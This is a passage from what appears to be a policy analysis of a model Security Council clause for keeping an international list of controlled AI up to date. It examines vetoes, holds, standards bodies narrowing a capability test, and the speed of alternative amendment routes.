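An emergency power to lower the threshold on day 30 would narrow the gap. If the urgent change lapses after 97 days, it ends on day 127, the same day the ordinary change takes effect if nobody objects. But if a member places a hold, the ordinary change may not take effect until day 187, and the old threshold would apply again for 60 days. An urgent change should therefore last until the ordinary procedure has finished.

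### A permanent member that holds every addition

Under the North Korea committee's rules, one permanent member could place a nine-month hold on every proposal to add AI to the Annex and then reject it.

Under the model clause, the Panel publishes the proposal on day 0 and sends the final version to the Committee on day 60. The member places its hold by day 67, and the Committee has until day 157 to agree on an alternative. If it doesn't, the Panel's version enters the Annex unless seven Council members have objected. The hold delays the change by 60 days, during which the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.2 if *g* is 3, or 1.3 if *g* is 6.

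The member can't stop the process by preventing a meeting, either, because under the clause a proposal takes effect whether or not the Committee meets. In November 2026, by contrast, Russia stalled the opening session of the conventional weapons conference by refusing to accept the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end. No other state backed the demand, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the session still adjourned.

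The member could still look for six allies or bargain for an alternative. It could also disable the Panel if the Committee appointed the evaluators by consensus, because one government could block every appointment until nobody was left to make a proposal. Nothing would then enter the Annex under sentence 5. The UN Secretary-General should therefore appoint the evaluators, and each should stay in office until a successor takes over.

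A more serious difficulty is that, before the resolution is adopted, a permanent member that expects to be outnumbered will probably insist on the power to block any change by itself. It could then reject every addition. The compute threshold would go out of date just as the North Korean lists did, though the capability test in the first Annex would last longer. Sponsors who make this concession should write the first Annex as if nobody will ever amend it.

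### A standards body that narrows a test

In the last case, the Annex cites the 1 March 2028 edition of a capability test. Evaluators give a model ten attempts at a laboratory procedure, and the model is covered if its chance of at least one correct answer is above 50%. The AI companies that dominate the standards body then publish a new edition with six attempts, saying this makes testing cheaper.

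For a model that is right in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer falls from 65% to 47%. The model would no longer be covered, even though its capabilities have not changed.

The law does not change when the standards body publishes the new edition, because the Annex still refers to the old one. The Panel could test the new edition on existing models to see which ones would no longer be covered. If it then declines to propose the new edition, the companies gain nothing from it.

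The clause works badly if the Panel agrees with them, perhaps because some of the same experts belong to both bodies. Scientists and governments can comment until day 60, and any Committee member can object by day 67. But sentence 5 then favours the companies, because the narrower test enters the Annex on day 157 unless the Committee agrees on an alternative or seven Council members object. This happens even if six governments have spent three months warning that the test lets dangerous models through.

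The drafter should therefore add a limit to sentence 5: "This rule does not apply to any part of a proposal that would release AI from coverage." All fifteen Committee members would then have to agree to the narrower test, while a proposal to cover more AI could still overcome a hold.

This makes mistakes harder to correct. One government could keep a whole category of harmless translation models in the Annex. Each developer could apply to the independent reviewer, but a case takes about nine months. For AI that might help someone make a weapon, wrongly keeping a model covered for nine months is usually less harmful than wrongly removing it from coverage.

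### The routes compared

The lags below run until a change takes legal effect internationally or, for the European standards, in EU law. They exclude any further time countries need to change their own laws.

| Route | Update lag observed | Who decides | Who can block | Who can appeal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control lists that the Council approves | 71 to about 345 days after publication | The group's members, then the Council | Any member of the group, then any permanent Council member | Nobody outside the group has a right to | The Council leaves an old version in force, or the group never lists AI |
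| Technical standards | About 38 months for airline passenger records, 41 for the first EU AI standard | Standards bodies, then the authority that cites the standard | In ISO, more than a quarter of the votes cast | National standards bodies, within ISO | The standard arrives late, or industry narrows it |
| Security Council committee | 15 to 34 days with a short deadline; no new technical list since October 2017 | Fifteen states by consensus | Any one of them | Listed people and companies, though one member can refuse | Members stop updating, or one places a hold |
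| Amendment by all parties | About 3 months for doping, 20 for Novichok | All parties, by vote or silence | Usually a third or more of the parties | Under the drug treaties, any party; elsewhere some can opt out | An objection waits for the yearly meeting, or opt-outs leave gaps |
| Model clause, with the added limit | None, as nobody has used it; 97 days by design, or 157 after a hold | The Panel proposes and the Committee adopts | Seven Council members, or any one for a release from coverage | Developers, to an independent reviewer | A permanent member vetoes the resolution, or the Panel makes no proposals |
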